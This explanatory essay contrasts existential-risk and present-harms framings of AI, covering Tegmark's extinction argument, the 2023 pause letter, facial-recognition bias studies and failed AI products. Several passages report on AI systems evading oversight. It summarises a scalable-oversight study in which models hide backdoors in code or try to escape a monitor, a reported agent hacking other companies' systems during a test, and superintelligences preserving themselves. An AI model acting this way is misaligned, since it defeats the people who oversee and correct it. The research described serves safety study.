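# The dispute between existential-risk and present-harms framings of AI, and whether it blocks cooperation

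## The two framings and how they came into conflict

People who want more restraint in the development of artificial intelligence disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some prioritize human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, is among the best known of this group. Others prioritize harms that AI systems and the companies behind them already cause: biased decisions, exploited workers, and the concentration of power in a few firms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington hold this view, and they add that talk of extinction hides those harms. The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. Both camps want to restrain the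 same companies, so it matters whether they can work together and, when they don't, whether the dispute is the reason.

### The harms and the fields that study them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. The idea owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they reach) and intensity (how badly each person suffers). He reserved the term for dangers that are both global and terminal, whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, although Bostrom granted that it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

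One of his examples concerns a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its designers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It does so by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked in the process. This happens without malice, because the designers gave a mistaken goal to a machine powerful enough to make the mistake irreversible.

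Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people, for example in its error rates. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a realistic hypothetical case in which a bank uses a machine learning system to recommend mortgage applications for approval, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the system can't discriminate because it isn't given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified applications, the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. It may have learned from the address field to mark down people who have lived in poor neighbourhoods. If the system is a complicated neural network, finding this out may be nearly impossible.

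Two research fields address such problems. AI safety studies failures, misuse and loss of control of AI systems, while AI ethics studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. Much safety research concerns ordinary malfunctions in present systems, and a person can spend a career in it without holding any view about human extinction. Some writers use "safety" more narrowly, to mean concern about extinction. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), for instance, defines the field by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

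### What a framing does

Two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about what to do first because they frame the situation differently. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy.

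Entman illustrated the effect with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain programme. When Kahneman and Tversky instead described that programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. The experiment shows that describing the same facts differently can change what people choose. But it asked only a single question about an imaginary disease, so it can hardly explain the convictions of researchers who have argued about AI for years and who also dispute some of the facts.

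The existential-risk framing gives priority to the danger that AI will cause extinction or escape human control. The present-harms framing gives priority to documented harms, such as bias, exploitation and concentrated power. Suppose someone with each view reads the file on the bank's mortgage system and accepts everything in it. The reader with the existential-risk framing is likely to notice that a company handed decisions to a machine its own engineers could not understand, and to worry about the same ignorance in a far more capable machine. This reader holds developers responsible when they build systems before understanding them, and wants research into how such systems work, or a limit on their power until the research succeeds. The reader with the present-harms framing notices the families who did not get a house. This reader holds the bank responsible for choosing to deploy the system,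 and might want compensation, a legal duty to explain refusals, or an end to the system's use. Either reader could ask for an independent audit.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar difference in how the two fields explain failure. Safety researchers often trace it to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions that build old inequalities into a system and then spread them at scale. Both fields use the word "alignment", which means roughly that an AI system's behaviour fits human values, but they apply it to different problems. Safety researchers treat alignment mainly as a matter of control, whereas ethics researchers ask whose values the system serves.

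A framing also affects what a person will accept as evidence. For Bostrom, a risk exists wherever people cannot yet rule out the bad outcome, so it would be absurd to wait for records of an extinction. He counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, observed in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that insurers have statistics for estimating the risk of asteroid strikes but none for AI catastrophes. He thought this made AI catastrophes more worrying. A researcher who begins with present harms looks for records from systems in use, such as refused loans, error rates by group, and complaints. By that standard, an argument about a machine nobody has built is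 weak evidence, however careful the reasoning.

### Where AI safety came from

AI safety began among philosophers and independent writers outside the laboratories. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked how to design a machine with benevolent goals and human or greater intelligence. Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared the next year. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members came to see preventing extinction as a leading moral priority, partly because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority.

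*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the subject an engineering agenda. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it for people who train machine learning systems. Its topic is accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and its main example is an office cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot only for speed, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. They may know exactly what they want but be unable to check every decision, such as whether a stray object is a candy wrapper or somebody's phone. Even with the right goal, the robot may learn through dangerous experiments, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or keep habits from the office that are unsafe on a factory floor.

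The robot and Bostrom's superintelligence both pursue an objective that leaves out something people care about, though they differ in how much damage they can do. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out the extreme scenarios because they thought they could discuss accidents productively without superintelligent machines, and that including them could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They also declared strong support for work on fairness, privacy and economic effects. Their choice was about method and did not commit them to thinking extinction unlikely. Two of them, Dario Amodei and John Schulman, later signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns about extinction.

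### Where AI ethics came from

AI ethics has older and more varied roots. Roytburg and Miller name critical theory, the study of how power works through institutions and ideas, and science and technology studies, the study of how society and technology shape each other. AI ethics researchers learned from these traditions to ask who builds a system, who profits from it and who is harmed by it.

Computer scientists also contributed to the present-harms framing. From about 2014, a series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning brought together researchers who wanted to measure and reduce bias. Some pursued individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Others worked on group fairness, which *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes as comparing acceptance rates or error rates between groups. The workshops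 led to a full conference, now called ACM FAccT, in New York on 23 and 24 February 2018. Its organisers expected more than 450 people from computing, statistics, law and the social sciences. One prize went to a study of a system that child-protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to predict risk when screening calls to a maltreatment hotline. The study combined statistical tests of the predictions with an account of the setting in which staff used them.

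FAccT's early output was more mathematical than the field's critical reputation suggests. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) analysed 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021 and found an outsized focus on machine learning and quantitative work about fairness, at the expense of broader AI policy and governance. They also surveyed people connected with the conference, some of whom complained of its close ties to industry. Only 60 of the 918 people approached replied, so the survey is a weak guide to the community as a whole and less reliable than the analysis of the papers.

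At this stage the two fields were not yet rivals, despite their different roots. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter had begun with a bank that discriminates and ended with machines more intelligent than people. Its list of things society should demand from algorithms started with responsibility, transparency and auditability, which is close to the name the fairness researchers chose. Three weeks before the New York meeting, another new conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society, opened in New Orleans. Its organisers listed value alignment, data handling and bias among the concerns that had prompted it (AIES, 2018). They held a public panel on the consequences of superhuman intelligence, and their sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (AIES, *Program Guide*, 2018).

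### The events of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The first work in its reference list was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT conference paper in which Bender, Gebru and two colleagues criticised the race towards ever larger language models. On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter's priorities in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. On 30 May the single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

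### Three meanings of "blocking cooperation"

The claim that this dispute blocks cooperation can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Blocked cooperation can mean that safety and ethics researchers do not write papers together. Roytburg and Miller tested this with the publication records of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. A gap in co-authorship could have causes other than the dispute. People who trained in different disciplines, draw on different funders and attend different conferences would seldom write together even if they had never quarrelled. Co-authorship records also do not measure how much the two groups read and use each other's work.

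The claim can also mean that the two sides do not support the same policies. The evidence for this is in signatures, testimony and positions on particular bills, but people can refuse to join a campaign without opposing its demands. Gebru and colleagues rejected the pause letter as a whole but agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, and that agreement would not show up in a count of signatures.

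Lastly, it can mean that the quarrel weakens both sides' influence on lawmakers. A legislator who hears one expert call extinction the urgent problem and another call it a fantasy may back neither, or pick whichever expert asks for less. This is the hardest version to establish, since it requires judging what lawmakers would have done had the experts agreed. Roytburg and Miller assert that policy frameworks increasingly show the same split as the research, but a co-authorship network cannot establish that. Even two groups that publish together and endorse the same bill could give a reluctant legislator a reason to wait by arguing in public over which danger the bill is meant to prevent.

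## The case for putting extinction first

Tegmark (2023) argued for the existential-risk framing in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME on 25 April 2023, about a month after the pause letter. He asked readers to imagine that a large asteroid was heading for Earth and that half of all astronomers gave it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. People would expect an all-out effort to deflect it, he argued. He then cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, and complained that the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation.

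Tegmark thinks AI is dangerous enough to deserve the response an asteroid heading for Earth would get, provided three claims are all true: machines can become far more intelligent than people, such machines may pursue goals that nobody intended, and competition pushes developers to continue regardless.

### Tegmark's argument step by step

Tegmark starts from the view that intelligence consists of processing information, and that it makes no difference whether carbon atoms in a brain or silicon atoms in a computer do the processing. If so, the human brain sets no upper limit on intelligence. He supports this philosophical argument by pointing out that AI has overtaken people at one task after another, and he invites doubters to name in public the tasks it will never manage. The record has grown since he wrote. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof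 of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, described the hypothesis as widely considered the hardest problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

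Tegmark relies on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s to get from human-level machines to superintelligence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Engineers already use this year's computers to design next year's, but people set the pace. Tegmark thinks that as machines take over the work, the time for each doubling could shrink from years to weeks or hours. Growth would end only at the limits of physics, which by his figures allow a lump of matter to do roughly 10^33 times more computing than the best hardware of 2023.

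Tegmark argues that a superintelligence could drive humanity extinct without hating people, just as people drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos. People were more intelligent and had other uses for the rhino's habitat and horns. Tegmark expects a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal to preserve itself and gather resources, since both would help it reach that goal. It might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, but he thinks humanity is much more likely to die from a side effect that people cannot predict, as the rhinos could not. He replies to the objection that AI cannot be conscious or have goals by saying that this would not comfort someone being chased by a heat-seeking missile.

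This step relies mostly on analogy, although developers have begun to report relevant behaviour. According to Democracy Now!, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that an experimental agent had hacked into several other companies' systems during what was supposed to be a controlled test, and Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine".

A more recent version of his argument puts less weight on extinction and more on who is in charge. In an October 2026 interview, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), he described superintelligent AI as a new species that could copy itself and build its own factories. People keep horses because they are useful or likeable, he said, but destroy ants that get in the way. He imagined robots that decide to cover California with data centres. If residents tried to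 stop the robots from knocking down houses, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence.

In 2023, Tegmark argued that competition was driving companies to build powerful AI despite the danger. He listed four precautions once recommended for such systems, all of which the industry had ignored: don't teach them to code, don't connect them to the internet, don't let outside programmers build on them, and don't start an arms race. He did not blame bad intentions, and he commended company leaders who had spoken openly about the danger, but he argued that "no player can pause alone" because the others would carry on. When people objected that a pause would let China win, he answered that losing control to a machine would be a defeat for every country.

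This step has the best evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers working for Tegmark's institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. This is what we would expect if his argument is right. It isn't conclusive, since a company might also revise a threshold because it decided the threshold was badly chosen, but it is hard to explain why four companies moved in the same direction if competition played no part.

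The last step is a judgement about priorities, based on expected deaths. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 800 million deaths. If Tegmark were a hundred times too pessimistic, the figure would still be 8 million. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the pause letter on similar grounds in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. This reasoning doesn't require longtermism. Tegmark writes about the billions of years in which humanity might flourish, but he also insists that superintelligence is a nearer problem than climate change or most people's retirement, so most of the people at risk are alive today.

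### Where the chain is weakest

An argument with several uncertain steps is less likely to be right than any one of them. Suppose that extinction requires machines to reach human level, go far beyond it, acquire goals that clash with ours, and meet no effective resistance. Someone who thought each step 80 percent likely, given the ones before, should put the chance of all four at about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, the figure is about 6 percent. Tegmark can accept either figure, because his conclusion requires only that the chance of extinction be higher than anyone would tolerate from an asteroid. His argument would be much weaker if one of the steps were close to impossible.

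The weakest step in the argument is the jump from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Good's reasoning shows that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might require running experiments and building chip factories, which take months however clever the planner is. Tegmark cited a prediction market in which forecasters expected the jump to take less than a year, but their forecasts are opinions about something none of them has observed. The speed of the jump also matters to the rest of the argument, because if AI passed human level slowly, developers would have years to discover bad goals in machines still too weak to resist correction.

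The computer scientist Cal Newport attacks the same link in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that enlarging today's language models won't be enough, and that AI companies assume their models will work out the rest themselves. Tegmark had answered a version of this in 2023. He argued that Good never assumed the machine's design would stay the same, and that humans reached modern science by inventing printing, universities and computers, not by growing bigger brains. He added that Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics after learning from much less data, on 12 watts of power, so far better designs must be possible. This reply establishes that better designs exist, but not whether AI would find them in weeks or in decades.

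Some of the people building these systems share the worry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement, Giella reported. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Tegmark's argument does not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. In an interview described by InternetUA, he asked how people would control billions of machines that were faster and smarter than them and could share what they learned almost instantly. People could be unable to overrule such machines even if they arrived gradually, although a gradual arrival would give more warning.

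The asteroid comparison has two weaknesses. Astronomers calculate the odds of an impact from measurements of an orbit, and their estimates converge as they measure more. The AI researchers' 10 percent is a summary of judgements, not calculated from measurements. The scientists in the film that gave the essay its title also have a workable plan for deflecting the object, while Tegmark admits that AI safety researchers have failed to produce a trustworthy plan and asks for more time.

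### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

The pause letter of 22 March 2023 was an attempt to get that time. The Future of Life Institute and the other signatories wanted a six-month halt that was public, verifiable and binding on all the main developers. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the halt, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside audits, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and they wanted more of it to focus on making existing systems accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

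They also had a longer list of requests for governments, which they wanted developers to help bring about:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real media from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
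- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Several of these would help someone mainly concerned about the bank's mortgage system, but the pause itself would not, because it applied only to training future models, not to systems already in use.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its signatories expressed their fears in four questions, first about propaganda and job losses, then about nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. They added that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. This mix of concerns may help explain why more than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, according to Reuters, and 27,565 by 5 May.

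Tegmark signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few researchers at DeepMind, one of the laboratories the letter addressed. Elon Musk's signature drew suspicion because he had business interests in AI and his foundation was a major donor to the institute. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

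The signatures do not show that 27,565 people put extinction first. In Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with them and that pranksters or opponents had added false names before the official launch. They said they had since checked the prominent names.

The Statement on AI Risk left much less room for interpretation, because its single sentence was about extinction, which it ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask for a pause, a regulator or anything else, and signing it did not commit anyone to act. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had not agreed to the pause when Tegmark wrote his essay in April, but both signed the statement five weeks later.

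Some supporters of this sentence were also thinking about present harms. One of the people behind it told Michigan Public (2023) that researchers had neglected both short-term and long-term harms while AI's abilities advanced quickly. Asked about harms that had already happened, the speaker named false arrests resulting from facial recognition, which works less well on Black people, and the spread of misinformation. In this view, the dangers lie on a spectrum and grow as systems become more capable.

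Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had not signed the pause letter, but he signed the statement, as did Bengio and Russell. Hinton became concerned largely because he changed his mind about timing. He told CBS in 2023 that he had long expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or fewer, and he did not rule out five. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to InternetUA. Bengio was struck by what GPT-4 could already do. He argued that it basically passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Researchers had once treated this as a test of human-level intelligence.

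Russell's reason has less to do with dates than with how AI is built. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which the pause letter cites, he argues that the usual approach is fundamentally mistaken because it gives machines a fixed objective, like the cleaning robot's, and anything the objective leaves out causes more harm as the machine becomes more capable. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

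All three know a great deal about how AI systems learn, so their opinions on how fast the systems are improving deserve weight. But none of them has any experience of a superintelligence, and equally distinguished colleagues disagree with them. Yann LeCun, who developed neural networks alongside Hinton and Bengio, considers the chance of losing control negligible.

### A calculation of the chance of losing control

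Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT tried to replace such opinions with a calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) examines a plan that several AI companies have considered for controlling systems more intelligent than people. Developers would use a weaker AI that they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one. Once they trusted the stronger one, it would supervise the next, and so on.

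The researchers treated each rung as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to escape it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's skill at the game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, while a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

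The model needs a rule that connects a system's general ability to its skill at a particular game. The researchers assumed that a system below some level of general ability can't play at all, and that above this level its skill rises in a straight line until it plays perfectly. They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. They measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The results roughly followed the predicted shape, with some deviations among the weaker systems.

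Language models then played four games that resemble parts of real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decided which of two persuasive debaters was right. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a malicious flaw in a program and another inspected it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tried to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tried to contain it and a third model narrated the outcome.

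The researchers used the fitted lines to calculate how many steps the ladder should have. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that a game favours Guards enough to give one an even chance against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides. By the paper's formula, a single step across the gap succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time.

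For a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, the estimates were as follows.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot the malicious flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop the AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Only the Debate result is encouraging, and only barely, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50 percent. The chances generally fell further for larger gaps.

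These figures are not the odds that a real superintelligence would escape. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for the ladder by assuming that the straight lines continue and that a failure on one rung doesn't make the next more or less likely. The Houdinis were ordinary models of early 2025 that had been instructed to be deceptive. In Wargames, weak and strong models did about equally well in that role, so the low figure there is poor evidence that more intelligent systems escape more easily. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot than the working backdoors from weaker models. The paper does show that the ladder can fail often even under tidy conditions, and that its success varies a great deal with the task.

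Engels and colleagues suggest that the same method, applied to more realistic games, could estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control, which they call the Compton constant. This would be the chance that the Guards do not win, although the paper at one point gives the Guards' win rate instead. The constant is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, in a story they describe as apocryphal, supported the first atomic test with his colleagues after they put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. For AI, LeCun puts the equivalent probability near zero, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and Hinton considers loss of control the default outcome.

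The paper also shows how a modest risk adds up when developers take it repeatedly. If each new system has a chance p of permanently escaping human control, the chance that humans are still in control after n systems is (1 − p)^n. With a 10 percent risk and one such system a year, that chance falls below half by the seventh year. Building fewer of these systems would help as much as making each one safer.

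Tegmark has since called on AI companies to calculate the Compton constant before they build a superintelligence. His paper cites two numerical limits that American regulators already set in other fields, fewer than one death per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. In a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, moderated by Shapira, Tegmark said that makers of drugs and aircraft must convince independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms, and that makers of superintelligence should have to do the same. Aviation regulators have decades of flights to count, but a company that ran the MIT calculation today would get a percentage that looked exact and depended mostly on which games it chose. Tegmark's own standard is stricter than any percentage. He wrote on a Future of Life Institute page about its researchers that he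 would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove it.

### What Tegmark says about present harms

Critics of the pause letter accused Tegmark's institute of neglecting people whom AI was already hurting. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, told Reuters in March 2023 that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He added that citing researchers in support of one sentence did not mean they endorsed the letter or that the institute agreed with all their views.

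In his TIME essay, Tegmark listed more than a dozen harms that AI could cause short of extinction, including discrimination, mass surveillance, lost jobs, inequality, harassment and the concentration of power, and wrote, "I support more focus on all of them." But he made no proposal for dealing with any of them in particular, and he ranked extinction above them. If superintelligence causes extinction in the coming decades, he wrote, "all other risks will stop mattering". He compared keeping quiet about extinction for the sake of those other risks to ignoring an asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

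He even reversed the distraction claim, complaining that most politicians, journalists and AI researchers talked about jobs and bias and hardly ever about superintelligence. His example was a statement in which present and past presidents of the largest society of AI researchers endorsed work on a long list of risks but left out superintelligence. He attributed the silence partly to money, since most AI researchers depend directly or indirectly on technology companies, and partly to a habit of mind that makes it hard to see past the immediate threat to a greater one behind it.

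By 2025 he was using present harms as part of the case for regulation. When his institute updated its ratings of AI companies that December, he told Fortune (2025) that companies chasing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. In a statement that The American Bazaar quoted, he cited AI-powered hacking and chatbots "driving people to psychosis and self-harm", and protested that American AI companies were still less regulated than restaurants. The following year he took part in a public discussion at MIT about children growing up with AI, the subject of Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he asked for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American agency that approves medicines before companies may sell them.

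The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on both kinds of danger, using nine indicators of current harms and four of existential safety. Anthropic got the best grade for current harms, a B-. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, and six failed. Using more indicators for current harms doesn't mean the institute cares more about them, but it does mean a company can't earn a good grade by planning for superintelligence while its present products hurt people.

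Tegmark ranks present harms below extinction because none of them could end everything else, but he traces both to companies being able to release powerful products without showing anyone that they are safe. A sceptic could reply that he mentions suicidal teenagers mainly to win support for a law against superintelligence. His motives are hard to judge from outside, but an agency that approved AI products before release would protect those teenagers either way. A harder test of his priorities would be a measure that helped only people harmed today, such as compensation for applicants whom the bank's system had wrongly refused. His argument gives no reason to oppose such a measure, but by his ranking it would have to wait if it competed with efforts to prevent extinction for money or political attention.

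## The case for putting present harms first

In March 2023, Gebru and Bender joined Angelina McMillan-Major, Bender's colleague at the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, in a statement against the pause letter. They don't think the bank's rejected applicants should have to wait. They argued that the harms of AI are already on record and that the people who build and sell the systems are responsible for them. They thought talk of "digital minds" makes the systems seem more capable and independent than they are, and they wanted the people AI harms to have a say in what companies build.

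People who put present harms first point to exploited workers, data taken from other people, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Content moderators in Kenya reported trauma and depression after viewing murders, rapes and child abuse to help train ChatGPT. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that some of them took home as little as $1.32 an hour. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, traces the concentration of power to the cost of building large systems. Google, Meta and Microsoft had enough data, computing infrastructure and money to push aside new competitors or buy them.

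Gebru and colleagues complained that the pause letter addressed none of these harms. That was too harsh, since its signatories had asked for watermarks and legal liability, but the pause itself would have left every existing system running. Gebru and colleagues wanted rules requiring the companies behind those systems to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs.

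### One documented harm in detail

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, noticed as a student that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face. Rolling Stone India reports that years later she got a similar program to work by wearing a white Halloween mask. One person's trouble with a camera could be due to bad lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) set out to measure the problem in *Gender Shades*.

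They first looked at two sets of photographs that researchers used to test face software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one set and 86.2 percent of the other, so a product could score well on either while failing on darker faces. They then built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and they grouped the three lighter types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The table gives the percentage of wrong guesses.

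| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the portraits but accounted for at least 61 percent of each service's errors. A buyer who saw only the last column might miss this disparity and think all three products worked tolerably well for everyone. Checking sex and skin colour separately would also have hidden part of the problem. Microsoft's service misclassified 10.7 percent of all women and 12.9 percent of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

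The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were as sharp as the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker women were still 23.8, 36.0 and 33.1 percent, and Microsoft's service misclassified only darker women, so photo quality could not account for the whole difference. Skin colour might not be the direct cause either, because the companies' training data may have contained too few faces with similar features or styles.

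The study tested software that guesses gender, so it does not show that police software, which matches a face to a name, has the same error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru called for tests of other tasks. Their figures also describe products from 2017, not those on sale today. The evidence that such errors hurt people comes from individual cases. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after a false facial-recognition match. Rolling Stone India reports that another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Police held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

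"Documented" therefore covers both controlled tests, which can show who gets worse results and by how much, and case records, which can show how an error harmed someone. Neither gives the total number of people harmed. But anyone can repeat a test and a company can fix its product in response, and neither is possible with a forecast of extinction. This makes the evidence for present harms much firmer than the evidence for Tegmark's chain of steps, though it does not settle which danger is larger.

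### Systems that do not work

Some AI harms have little to do with bias and occur because the product doesn't work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws on a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists helped compile. It selects 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed, and sorts them by cause. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as judging character from appearance. Others had faulty designs, broke down in conditions their makers didn't anticipate, or never had the abilities sellers advertised.

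MIDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening tool gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record, which kept him out of low-income housing. He spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

Raji and colleagues think that critics of AI often make the same mistake as its promoters by assuming that the products work. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mainly check that it selects people from protected groups at a high enough rate, and rarely check whether it can predict who will do the job well, so a tool that picked applicants at random could pass. They consider fear of losing control of AI an extreme case of this assumption and call it "extremely premature", because the products would first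 have to work.

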